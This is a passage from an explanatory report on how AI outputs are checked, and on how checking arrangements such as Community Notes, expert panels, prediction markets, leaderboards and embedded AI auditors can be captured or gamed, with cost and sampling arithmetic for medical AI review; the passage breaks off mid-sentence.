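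Experts who accepted the same result still reacted differently. Reuters, which Tsai also quotes, reported that Anthropic's "long-term confidence" in the two standards had fallen. Valsorda (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026) found the result reassuring because it suggested that AI companies had examined the standards and this was the best attack they could find. Ryan (*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, 2026) advised organizations already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce a more serious mistake. Ryan expected the full implications to take weeks or months to work out.

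The US standards agency, NIST, responded on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards (NIST, 2026). It urged organizations to adopt them much faster, starting with their most critical systems.

Outsiders could examine all of this because the papers and proofs were public. The details of some other weaknesses, which Anthropic and OpenAI found separately in cryptography that now protects the internet, are not. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that these weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's new standards. They had told the US government, but the public doesn't know which systems are weak. Valsorda inferred from official advice that they probably include 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the experts who could explain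 the situation are staying quiet. Secrecy may give people time to replace vulnerable systems, but it also leaves outsiders with nothing to check.

### When specialists write the wrong answers

Splitting up the work can fail if nobody is assigned to check the most important part. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level knowledge used in some research on AI voting, has 2,500 questions written by specialists in many fields. Other specialists reviewed a question only after leading AI models had failed to answer it correctly, but the reviewers didn't have to verify the answer in full if that would take more than about five minutes.

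Keeping only the questions that AI models get wrong makes an exam harder, but it also raises the share of questions whose official answer is wrong. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and the models get 80% of the sound questions right. The filter keeps 190 of the 950 sound questions. It keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. Faulty questions therefore rise from 5% of the submissions to about 21% of the exam.

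In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse audited the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used an AI research tool to search the literature and had human experts evaluate a sample. It estimated that published evidence directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a few atoms of this artificial element, and FutureHouse objected that it may be neither a gas nor noble.

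After a further expert review, the exam's makers put the figure for biology, chemistry and health at about 18%. The two estimates don't cover exactly the same questions, and experts can disagree about whether a paper contradicts an answer or just makes different assumptions. Even if the lower figure is right, someone who knew every true answer would score only about 82% in those subjects. The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions.

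### Dividing up a treatment recommendation

The same approach can help with medical advice if people are clear about what each check covers. Suppose a patient who takes rilpivirine tablets with breakfast asks a chatbot about heartburn at night. The chatbot recommends 20 mg of famotidine at bedtime and cites the rilpivirine label. No single check can approve this advice, but several people and programs can each check part of it:

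| Part of the recommendation | Who or what can check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The label exists and allows famotidine | A program can find the label, and a pharmacist can read it | Whether the advice follows the label's conditions |
| 20 mg is within the dose limit | Prescribing software | Whether the patient's records are complete and up to date |
| Famotidine suits this patient | A doctor who can ask questions and examine the patient | Facts that the patient forgets or doesn't know |
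| Relief is worth the extra trouble and risk | The patient, with a doctor explaining the options | Nobody else can settle this |

The citation check has the same limits as in court, because finding a source is easier than showing that it supports the claim. The dose check is the most mechanical, but the right dose still depends on the patient. People with poor kidney function may need less famotidine, so software without a recent kidney test result could approve too high a dose.

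The advice could pass all four checks and still be wrong. According to the label, patients should take famotidine at least twelve hours before rilpivirine or at least four hours after it. If the patient takes famotidine at bedtime, at 11 p.m., and rilpivirine with breakfast at 8 a.m., the gap is only nine hours. The pharmacist confirmed that the label allows famotidine, the amount passed the software check, and the doctor agreed that the drug was suitable, but nobody compared the twelve-hour requirement with the patient's bedtime.

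Mistakes like this occur where one checker's conclusion becomes another's assumption. In the mathematical cases, they arose between the formal statement and what people meant by it. Here, one person should be responsible for following the whole recommendation from the source to the patient's day. A debate between two AI systems might also help, since one of them could win by pointing out the nine-hour gap.

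The links between the parts of a recommendation can matter more than the parts themselves. Suppose all four parts of a recommendation are right, but each of the three links between them holds only 90% of the time. If the links fail independently, the whole recommendation is right only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73% of the time, and more checks on the individual parts won't improve that.

Once someone has written down the patient's schedule, a program can check the nine-hour gap. It can't check whether the record leaves out something important, such as another medicine the patient buys without a prescription, though it can prompt a doctor to ask about common omissions.

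It is also hard to test whether the chatbot should have recommended something else. Night-time heartburn might improve if the patient ate dinner earlier, or it might be a symptom of a different illness. The recommendation mentions neither possibility, so dividing it into parts won't reveal them. A doctor who writes down a plan before reading the chatbot's is more likely to notice what is missing.

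The patient's preferences have no reference standard. One person might be happy to take famotidine at 7 p.m. every day, while another might prefer to put up with some heartburn or ask about a different HIV drug. A panel of doctors could agree on the best choice for most people and still be wrong about what this patient wants.

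## Which arrangements can be captured or gamed?

Anyone with a stake in the verdict can try to capture the people who check AI outputs, but each arrangement has a different weak point. An open crowd is the easiest to flood with votes, an expert panel depends on whoever appoints it, and an auditor inside an AI company sees only what the company agrees to show. Most of the evidence comes from checks of human claims and medical products, and the rest comes from AI-written notes on X, a public ranking of chatbots, and audits of AI companies.

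### Four ways to influence a verdict

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and outsiders check its answers. The company could try to influence them in four ways:

- **Flooding:** adding many people or accounts that vote together
- **Appointments:** controlling who sits on a panel, or who can remove its members
- **Payment and pressure:** rewarding checkers for a verdict, or making them afraid to give another
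- **Information:** limiting what checkers can see or what they may publish

Governments, political groups and volunteers with a cause can use the same methods.

A company can capture a panel even when every checker on it is honest. Some pharmacists may sincerely believe that two hours is long enough between the HIV drug rilpivirine and any antacid. If the company knows who they are, it can fill the panel with them, and they will vote to approve its chatbot's wrong answer.

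### Flooding a rating crowd

On X, a Community Note needs support from people who usually disagree with each other. This rule is meant to stop one political side from controlling the result. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how well it works by running X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. The simulation let them decide in advance which notes were helpful and which raters were honest, which nobody knows for certain on the real platform. Each of the main runs had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings.

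A coordinated group of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress nearly all the helpful notes it targeted. The percentage needed depended on how divided the other raters were and which notes they chose to rate. In one set of runs, the algorithm published about 1% of the targeted notes, down from about 20%, while other notes were hardly affected.

X's algorithm ignores raters whose ratings often conflict with the outcomes. This worked in the simulations when bad raters were rare, but once there were enough of them to change the outcomes, the algorithm could no longer distinguish them from honest raters.

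The simulated raters followed simple rules, so the percentages may not carry over to real people. Five percent of X's raters would also be a large group, up to about 30,000 people, because as many as 605,000 people write or rate notes in a month (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*).

A group's share of raters can understate its influence. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small minority of users supplies a disproportionate share of the ratings. If a tenth of raters gave half of all ratings, they would each give, on average, five times as many as the average rater. A group of these frequent raters that made up 2% of all raters would then supply about 10% of ratings.

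There may already be a real case involving far fewer people. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election against notes on posts by the Conservative Party and its candidates. Notes on 84 of these posts disappeared at a higher rate than usual. Indicator couldn't establish who ran the accounts, and some of the accounts' objections were correct. Notes on politicians' posts are likely to attract hostile ratings from people acting alone, so it is hard to say how many notes disappeared because of the five accounts.

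### What X's defenses can and can't do

Laprevotte reports that X has tightened its rating thresholds. A higher threshold makes it harder to push a bad note through, but it also makes a good note easier to block, because fewer hostile ratings can keep it below the threshold.

X also looks for coordinated ratings. BetaNews' *X uses 'robustness update' to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025) describes a May 2025 change meant to detect signs of manipulation. Social Media Today quotes X's explanation of another change, under which ratings with "anomalous correlations" no longer help a note achieve helpful status. The outlet compares this to treating the coordinated ratings as if they came from one user. That is sensible for the same reason that ten AI judges that make the same mistakes shouldn't count as ten. But X's quoted explanation mentions only ratings that help a note get published,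 while the simulated groups and the five British accounts were trying to keep notes hidden.

Protecting against both kinds of manipulation at once is difficult. Laprevotte's alternative rule compares new notes with ones X has already published. Adding it to X's system reduced the share of target notes that one established account could suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%, but raised the share that five accounts could get published from 4.0% to 17.7%.

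Another defense is to make people earn their influence. Since September 2022, X has scored contributors on whether their ratings match each note's final status, and new contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. Writers can't submit new notes if at least three of their last five have a "not helpful" status. These rules make it slower to bring in new accounts. But as *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) points out, the system may also push contributors to give the verdict they expect from everyone else. That can weaken the independence that makes it worth asking many people. For example, a contributor who knows the four-hour rule for rilpivirine could lose points for rejecting a popular note that says two hours.

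AI-written notes concentrate influence in a different way. Since 2024, the top 1% of note authors have written 36% of all helpful notes, and Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that a handful of AI note writers now produce most of them. People still rate these notes, but anyone who controls a prolific AI writer can influence which posts get corrected and which sources the corrections cite.

### Where should Meta hold back?

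Meta's Oversight Board is a panel of outside experts that reviews the company's decisions about content. Meta asked it which countries to leave out when expanding Community Notes beyond the United States. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, neither supports nor opposes the expansion, but it lists conditions under which Meta should wait:

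| Conditions in a country | The Board's advice |
|---|---|
| Repressive human rights record and weak civil society | Leave out at first, until Meta shows that it can protect contributors' privacy |
| History of large, coordinated disinformation networks | Leave out at first, until data show that Meta's safeguards work |
| Crisis or long-running conflict | Don't introduce notes |
| Major election, and safeguards that can't handle the risks | Don't introduce notes before or during the election |
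| Languages that Meta can't yet support properly | Delay |
| Persistent obstacles to internet access | Leave out |
| Violent divisions that don't fit on a single scale | Use extreme caution and test in more familiar settings first |

An algorithm that looks for agreement between opponents can fail even when nobody manipulates it. Two large groups may disagree about almost everything but share a prejudice against a minority. The algorithm could then approve a false or hateful note about that minority, especially if few of its members are contributors.

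The Board gives more weight to harm that notes could cause than to harm they could fail to prevent, so exposing a contributor to a repressive government counts for more than publishing a correction too late. It says this can't be an absolute rule, because several moderate problems can add up to a good reason for leaving a country out.

Meta told the Board that it had not detected any coordinated gaming of its notes. It requires contributors' accounts to be more than six months old and admits people from the waitlist gradually and at random, which makes it harder for a group to join all at once. But the Board couldn't test whether these safeguards work, because Meta gave it only some summary figures, in confidence, and not the kind of ratings and notes data that X makes public.

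Just Security's *The Meta Oversight Board’s Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout*, whose authors had given evidence to the Board, explains that the Board's advice is not binding. The Board asked Meta to report every six months on how it chooses countries during the initial expansion. Meta said in its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, that it was implementing this "in part" and would discuss the reports' format and content as the expansion develops.

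Just Security also mentions reports that Meta has considered ending the Board's funding by 2028. Even if the Board's members are independent in their opinions, Meta, the company they review, controls much of their evidence and may decide whether the Board continues.

### How a small group took over Croatian Wikipedia

Volunteer communities usually give some members extra powers, such as the power to block other people. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes how a small group of administrators used these powers to control Croatian Wikipedia from at least 2011 to 2020. The group added far-right bias and false information, reversed the edits of people who objected, and blocked or banned those people.

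One example was Croatian Wikipedia's article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the fascist regime that ruled Croatia during the Second World War. From 2017 to 2020, the article called Jasenovac a "collection and labor camp", while the English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. The Croatian article also gave historians' figures for the number of victims no more weight than the much lower figures from known deniers. Wikipedia's requirement for sources didn't prevent this, because someone has to decide how much weight each source deserves, and the administrators could block anyone who disagreed.

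Kharazian and colleagues interviewed members of the Croatian and Serbian Wikipedia communities about why Serbian Wikipedia seemed to have largely avoided the same fate, despite being similar in size and age and facing similar threats. They propose that three features together made Croatian Wikipedia vulnerable: people saw it as a valuable target, its early administration was not very open, and its members preferred personal and informal ways of running things to formal ones. Because the study compared only two communities, it is hard to tell how much each feature mattered.

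The takeover lasted years, even though Wikipedia keeps a public record of edits. Editors raised the problem on a public discussion page in 2013. According to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*, several Croatian editors tried to regain control and failed. The group's leader, an administrator known as Kubura, had used fake accounts to manipulate discussions and staff elections on the site, so the takeover involved both flooding and control over appointments.

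In *Croatian Wikipedia*, Smallbones (2021) reports that a wider discussion among Wikipedia editors led to a ban on Kubura across all the projects in November 2020. New administrators took over, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, published an outside expert's report on the events. Kharazian and colleagues credit much of the recovery to volunteers. But the local volunteers couldn't do it alone, because the people they needed to remove controlled the removal process.

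A more recent case shows the risk of relying on an outside authority. On March 30, 2026, the Foundation banned at least six prominent editors of Serbian Wikipedia from all its projects. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026), in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*, think complaints of nationalist bias probably influenced the decision. But an experienced editor told them the six included both supporters and opponents of the Serbian government and didn't seem to be working together.

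As usual with such bans, the Foundation gave no public explanation. Three other administrators gave up their powers soon afterwards. Any authority strong enough to rescue a captured community can also decide who runs it, and without the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the Foundation stopped another takeover or removed people who had done nothing seriously wrong.

### How long does a manipulated price last?

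People can manipulate a prediction market with money instead of votes. A company that wants a drug trial to look promising could bet on its success until the price rises. Other traders would then have a reason to bet against the company, because they would profit if the trial failed.

In a laboratory experiment, Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) found that this correction worked. Some participants had an incentive to distort the price, but the others allowed for it in their own trades, and the market was no less accurate.

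Prediction markets can take much longer to correct manipulated prices outside the laboratory. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi placed random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a forecasting site that mainly uses play money. The effects on prices faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more trading, or an outside source of probabilities to compare with the price.

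Play money gives people less reason to correct a mistake, so markets with large real stakes may recover faster. But a market on whether a chatbot gave the right advice about an uncommon drug would probably have few traders and no outside estimate. Even a price that recovers within two months doesn't help much if a hospital has to act on the answer the same day.

### Choosing which AI scores to publish

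Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) ranks AI models by popular vote. Users enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Hiding the names makes it harder to vote for a favorite company, but it doesn't stop companies from influencing which models appear in the ranking.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues criticized the site for letting some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They found that Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's votes, while 83 models with publicly available weights received less than a third combined. A company can use this data to train its next model to win more votes.

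Picking the highest-scoring of several versions inflates the score even if none is better than the others. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and chance moves each score up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. If the site ranked the chosen version only on new votes, this inflation would gradually disappear, but any advantage from having learned what voters like would remain.

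The site's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors. They said that any developer could submit models for testing, and that one company's decision to submit more of them didn't make the ranking unfair to others. This answers the charge of favoritism better than it answers the statistical problem, which arises even if everyone has the same right to submit 27 versions. A small developer may not have 27 versions to submit. (Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, a company whose models compete in the ranking, so the critics had an interest in the result too.)

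Meta's entry also showed why people need to know exactly which model received the votes. The version of Llama 4 that scored well was tuned for conversation and was not the one Meta released to the public. The operators said Meta had not followed their policy as they expected, and they made the policy clearer.

### Do payments change experts' votes?

Experts often have financial ties to the companies whose products they judge. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined about 15 years of votes on committees that advise the US drug regulator. On average, members had a 52% chance of voting for the company whose drug was under review, compared with 63% for members with ties only to that company and 84% for those who served on an advisory board for that company alone. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such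 bias.

These differences are a problem for anyone choosing a panel, because a company's paid advisers are more likely to support it, whatever the reason. They don't prove that the payments changed anyone's mind, since companies may hire experts who already like their drugs.

Members' ties to a company usually have little effect on a committee's decision. If a tie raises one member's chance of voting in the company's favor from 52% to 63% on a committee of 12, the company gains an average of 0.11 votes. Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006) found that, in an earlier set of drug committee meetings, excluding members with conflicts of interest would have reduced support for the drug in most meetings but would not have changed which side had the majority.

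The evidence on treatment guidelines is less certain. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) pooled earlier studies and found that guidelines whose authors had conflicts of interest were 1.26 times as likely to favor the product. The plausible range was 0.93 to 1.69, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Replacing a whole committee

Control over appointments can change a panel much more than payments to a few members. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the US government on who should receive which vaccines. On June 9, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 of its members. He said the committee had persistent conflicts of interest and that a "clean sweep" was necessary to restore public confidence.

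Kanter and colleagues wrote in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025 that the share of the committee's members with a reported conflict of interest had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024.

Kennedy named eight new members two days after the dismissals. Later that month, the new committee voted against using flu vaccines that contain thimerosal, a preservative with mercury in it. In December 2025, it voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every baby and to have parents decide with a doctor if the mother tested negative for the virus. The American Academy of Pediatrics continued to recommend the dose for all newborns and, with other medical groups, challenged some of the government's vaccine changes in court. Several states formed alliances to issue their own advice.

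These changes also affect the grading of medical AI, because researchers often use official recommendations as their reference standard. A chatbot that recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn would have agreed with the committee in November 2025 and disagreed with it a month later, although the chatbot's answer and the pediatricians' advice stayed the same. Replacing an official panel can therefore change the results of a test that relies on that panel alone.

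### Auditors inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. The companies control most of the information the evaluators need, so the terms of access matter a lot.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

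In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay a report.

Broad access is especially valuable for finding problems nobody expected. If an assessor and a company agree to examine how a model behaves in security tests, the assessor may never see a problem elsewhere in the company that an employee might come across by accident.

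The right to redact is weaker than a veto, but it can still change what readers conclude. A company may have good reasons to remove details that would help a hacker or a competitor, but outsiders can't judge those reasons unless the auditor is free to say that something important is missing. Delays can also make a report less useful, because the company may have replaced the model before the report comes out.

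Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for a government regulator, and a bank can't choose a different regulator or dismiss the examiners. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose to give their evaluators access. An auditor that hopes to keep its access has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if nobody asks it to change its report.

### What can openness, random assignment and rotation fix?

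The evidence points to a different main weakness in each arrangement, and to different remedies:

| Arrangement | Most exposed to | Most useful protection |
|---|---|---|
| Open rating crowd | Flooding | Assigning raters at random |
| Volunteer community | Control over administrators | An outside body that can remove them and has to explain why |
| Prediction market | Flooding with money | More traders and an outside estimate |
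| Public AI ranking | Selective publication of results | Publishing every version's score |
| Expert panel | Control over appointments | Fixed, overlapping terms that an official can't cut short |
| AI auditors | Limits on what they see and publish | Access and publication rights that the company can't withdraw |

Open data helps outsiders find manipulation. Truong and colleagues could test X's algorithm because X had published it, and they couldn't do the same for Meta's system. But *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that the available data can't clearly separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation. People can also document a problem in public for years without being able to end it, as happened on Croatian Wikipedia. Under a repressive government, detailed public data might help officials identify contributors, which was one of the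 Oversight Board's concerns.

Random assignment prevents a group from choosing which answers to vote on. If 100 of a crowd's 10,000 raters are working together and anyone can vote on any answer, all 100 can vote on the same one. If the system instead picks 20 raters at random for each answer, the chance that at least one of them belongs to the group is about 18%.

Random assignment works much less well if the group makes up a large part of the crowd. A group with 20% of the raters would still get a majority of the 20 places less than once in a thousand draws. But if an answer needs 80% approval to pass, five votes are enough to block it, and the group would get at least five places in 37% of draws. Random assignment also can't correct a mistake that most people in the crowd share.

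Choosing auditors by lot from a list of qualified organizations would similarly stop an AI company from picking the friendliest one, but it wouldn't give the auditor any more access.

Rotation limits how long one person can build up power or grow close to the people under review. It also requires enough qualified replacements, which volunteer communities may not have. Bluerasberry and colleagues report that Serbian Wikipedia has 10 active administrators for more than 704,000 articles, and that English Wikipedia's number recently fell to a record low of 411.

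Rotation protects a panel only if nobody can replace all its members at once. The members of the US vaccine committee served overlapping terms, which would have kept the administration from appointing a majority until 2028, according to Kennedy's department. Kennedy avoided that delay of about three years by dismissing all the members.

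## What does checking cost, and how much can it cover?

Checking one AI output can cost a few cents or hundreds of dollars, depending mostly on how long the check takes. Volunteers work for free, but there aren't enough of them. Checking only a sample saves money, though a small sample can't rule out rare mistakes.

### What one verdict costs

Pay is only part of the cost. Somebody has to recruit and train the checkers, people have to wait for the verdict, and wrong verdicts do harm:

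cost per answer = recruiting + (checkers × time × pay) + delay + (chance of a missed error × its harm) + (chance of a false alarm × its cost)

Suppose a hospital pays a pharmacist $60 an hour to check a chatbot's answers, at three minutes each. In this made-up example, 2% of the answers are wrong, and each error that gets through does $500 of harm on average. The pharmacist catches half of the errors but also flags 5% of the sound answers, and each false alarm takes up $20 of someone else's time. The hospital could add a second pharmacist and hold back any answer that either of them rejects. Leaving out recruiting and delay, the costs per answer are:

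| | One pharmacist | Two pharmacists |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $3.00 | $6.00 |
| Missed errors | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| False alarms | $0.98 | $1.91 |
| Total | $8.98 | $10.41 |

The second pharmacist halves the harm from missed errors but is worth the money only if a missed error does more than about $790 of harm. That assumes the two pharmacists miss errors independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, the break-even figure is higher.

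### Pay and time

Studies from earlier sections give some idea of the range. The figures for volunteers and fact-checkers come from *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute.

| Check | Time or payment |
|---|---|
| Crowd worker marks a photograph of an eye | 5 cents |
| App users label a lung ultrasound clip | 46 cents in prizes per clip, for all users together |
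| Expert labels a lung ultrasound clip | About 16 seconds |
| Volunteer rates a Community Note | Unpaid, about 1.5 minutes (assumed) |
| Freelancer researches an AI's answer to a two-choice question | About 20 minutes |
| Professional checks a claim | Hours to days, sometimes weeks |

The image tasks didn't involve AI outputs, and a chatbot's answer usually takes longer to check than a picture.

To compare these with professional reviews, assume that a physician costs $150 an hour and a lawyer $300. (These are illustrative figures, not published rates for reviewing AI outputs.) A physician who spends two minutes on a chatbot's answer costs $5. A lawyer who spends 20 minutes checking whether a case supports an argument costs $100, and a panel of three costs $300.

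Having six experts label the 1,991 lung clips that only the crowd labeled would have cost about $7,750 at the physician's rate. The crowd's prizes for the whole project came to $1,100. But the six experts had already spent about ten hours labeling the clips used to train and test the crowd, and that time would have cost around $1,530. The crowd was cheap partly because one batch of expert work prepared it to label thousands of similar clips.

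### Volunteers are free but scarce

Purnell analyzed 423,915 Community Notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 written by 24 AI accounts. Volunteers gave 304 ratings for every AI note that X published and 908 for every human note it published. At a minute and a half per rating, that is 7.6 hours of volunteers' time per published AI note and 22.7 hours per human note.

A well-liked note can pass with a few dozen ratings, but the totals are high because they include ratings of all the notes that X never published. AI notes did better because X published them about twice as often and each received about a third fewer ratings. Purnell also says fewer ratings were wasted on AI notes that the crowd rejected, but this made little difference. Without the rejected notes, the figures would be 297 and 877.

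The comparison may make the AI look better than it is, because AI and human writers chose different posts. When Li and Bakker looked only at posts that had both AI and human notes, they found that X published the human notes more often, though its rules put the AI at a disadvantage.

Purnell's figures imply that about 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes received a verdict, favorable or not. Another 7,040 AI notes had too few ratings, and Purnell estimates that X would have published 6,193 of them if enough people had rated them. That estimate assumes these notes were as good as the same writers' other notes, but some may have got few ratings because they weren't very useful.

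About 1.4 million people had enrolled, so X lacks people's time and interest. The main reward for rating notes is permission to write them, which is no incentive for people who don't want to write. The AI accounts' share of new notes rose from 0.2% in September to 12.7% in March. Their operators can produce more notes whenever they want, but each note needs ratings from the same volunteers.

### How much professional work did the AI notes replace?

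Purnell estimates that the AI notes replaced between $577,000 and $3.4 million of professional fact-checking. R Street is a free-market think tank, and the study also urges Congress to avoid European-style rules on content moderation and to override some state AI laws. The R Street Institute's *New R Street Study*, a press release, presents these recommendations alongside the findings. Evidence that volunteers and AI can do fact-checkers' work cheaply helps R Street's case, so it is worth looking closely at the assumptions. (The counts of notes and ratings come from X's public data, which anyone can analyze.)

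Purnell had no reliable figure for how long a professional would take to check a note, so the estimate uses a range from 20 minutes to two hours. The hourly rate of $55.11 is an average for freelance editors, not fact-checkers. The estimate also counts all 31,464 AI notes, although X published only 5,673 of them. Counting only those gives much lower figures:

| Time per professional check | Value of all AI notes | Value of published AI notes |
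|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | $578,000 | $104,000 |
| 1 hour | $1,734,000 | $313,000 |
| 2 hours | $3,468,000 | $625,000 |

Purnell values the time that volunteers spent rating AI notes at $15 an hour, or $646,500 in total, which is more than any figure in the last column. But the study subtracts only $103,500, for ratings that called a note unnecessary, and treats the time spent on successful notes as a productive investment. That time is still a cost, because the volunteers could have spent it on other notes.

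On these assumptions, the published AI notes saved labor only if a professional would have needed more than about two hours for each. That is possible, since some checks take days, but many notes correct obvious mistakes. Leaving out volunteers' time, on the grounds that they enjoy the work, would make the result more favorable.

### Can editing take longer than writing?

Doctors who check AI drafts often have to correct them too. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) studies AI-drafted replies using 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a rural US health system. The researchers used most of the exchanges to train models and kept several hundred messages for testing. A program compared each draft with a clinician's reply and counted what the clinician would have to delete and add.

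Suppose a doctor would write four sentences and the AI's draft has ten, two of which match the doctor's. The doctor keeps those two, deletes eight and adds two. The study's score is:

(2 × matches) / (2 × matches + deletions + additions) = 4 / (4 + 8 + 2) = 29%

Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this as the share of editing that the draft saves. Their best models scored 25% to 26%.

According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts of messages to patients than they would writing their own. This is an inference, because nobody measured how long doctors took. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts won't help substantially until doctors edit less than 30% of the content. He also says that colleagues save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

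The time a doctor spends checking a draft could cancel out the time it saves. If a reply takes four minutes to write and the draft saves a quarter of that, the doctor gains one minute. Reading the draft and checking its facts could easily take longer.

But the scores may understate how useful the drafts are. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored only 24%. A doctor might be happy to send a colleague's sensible reply with few changes, even if they would have written it differently.

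A more important difference is that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while the smaller models, when given no special instructions or training, did so in only 2% of theirs. In one case, a woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the medicine might require changes to her diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

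Evidence from a real health system is mixed. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts they received. The drafts cut patients' wait for a reply by 6.76%, although staff took slightly more steps to send one. The AI also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that staff never answered, which gave staff more to read for no benefit.

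Better drafts or editing tools could reduce the work of editing. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians thought drafts from two systems run by their own institution would need less editing than drafts from Epic, a medical-records company, but the study covered only 51 messages. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors found it less work to tell the AI what to change than to edit the text themselves. However, the AI occasionally introduced new errors, so someone had to check the text again.

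### Checking less as evidence builds up

Organizations that can't afford to check everything can start with full checks and then reduce them. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, describes the company's plan:

| Stage | Physicians' role |
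|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week |
| Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician |

To move to the next stage, the AI needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

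Patients pay $4.99 a month, which makes it hard to keep checking everything. At $150 an hour, $4.99 would buy two minutes of one physician's time and leave nothing for the company's other costs.

The state's contract gives the company a reason to care about errors that nobody catches. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company can't use its terms of service to avoid legal liability for physical or medical harm. The agreement also specifies that the state doesn't endorse the technology.

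### What 100 clean cases can prove

Suppose the physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions. The true error rate could still be about 3%, because an AI that gets 3% of prescriptions wrong has a 0.97¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 5%, of getting all 100 right. By the usual 95% standard, n cases without an error rule out error rates above about 3/n. Ruling out error rates above 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

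This assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches half, an error rate of 6% looks like 3%, so the same evidence rules out only half as much:

| Reviewer catches | Possible error rate after 100 clean cases | After 500 clean cases | Clean cases needed to rule out 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every error | 3.0% | 0.6% | About 3,000 |
| Half of errors | 5.9% | 1.2% | About 6,000 |
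| A third of errors | 8.9% | 1.8% | About 9,000 |

The bottom row is plausible, since the average physician in a simulation with AI-drafted messages caught only a third of the flawed drafts. Using two physicians helps. If each independently catches half of the errors and either can flag a case, together they catch 75%, and 100 cases in which neither finds an error rule out error rates above about 4%.

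The pilot's target of 95% agreement is a weaker test than a clean run. The AI could pass with five disagreements in 100 cases, and that result is compatible with a long-run disagreement rate of about 10%. (Some of those disagreements might be the physician's mistake.)

The third stage would take a long time to rule out rare errors. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would provide 100 cases a month, so collecting 3,000 would take 30 months, but the agreement lasts 12. A major update to the AI would also restart the count, because the earlier cases tested a different system.

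A random sample is good for estimating how often the AI is wrong, but it does little to protect individual patients. On average, a 10% sample includes a tenth of the bad prescriptions, and the physician reviews those after the patients have received them.

### Which answers should people check first?

Triage means reviewing the outputs that seem more dangerous or more likely to be wrong. Nolla's pilot already does some of this. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the AI sends a clinician any case that needs more than a cream or other topical treatment.

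A review is worth its cost if:

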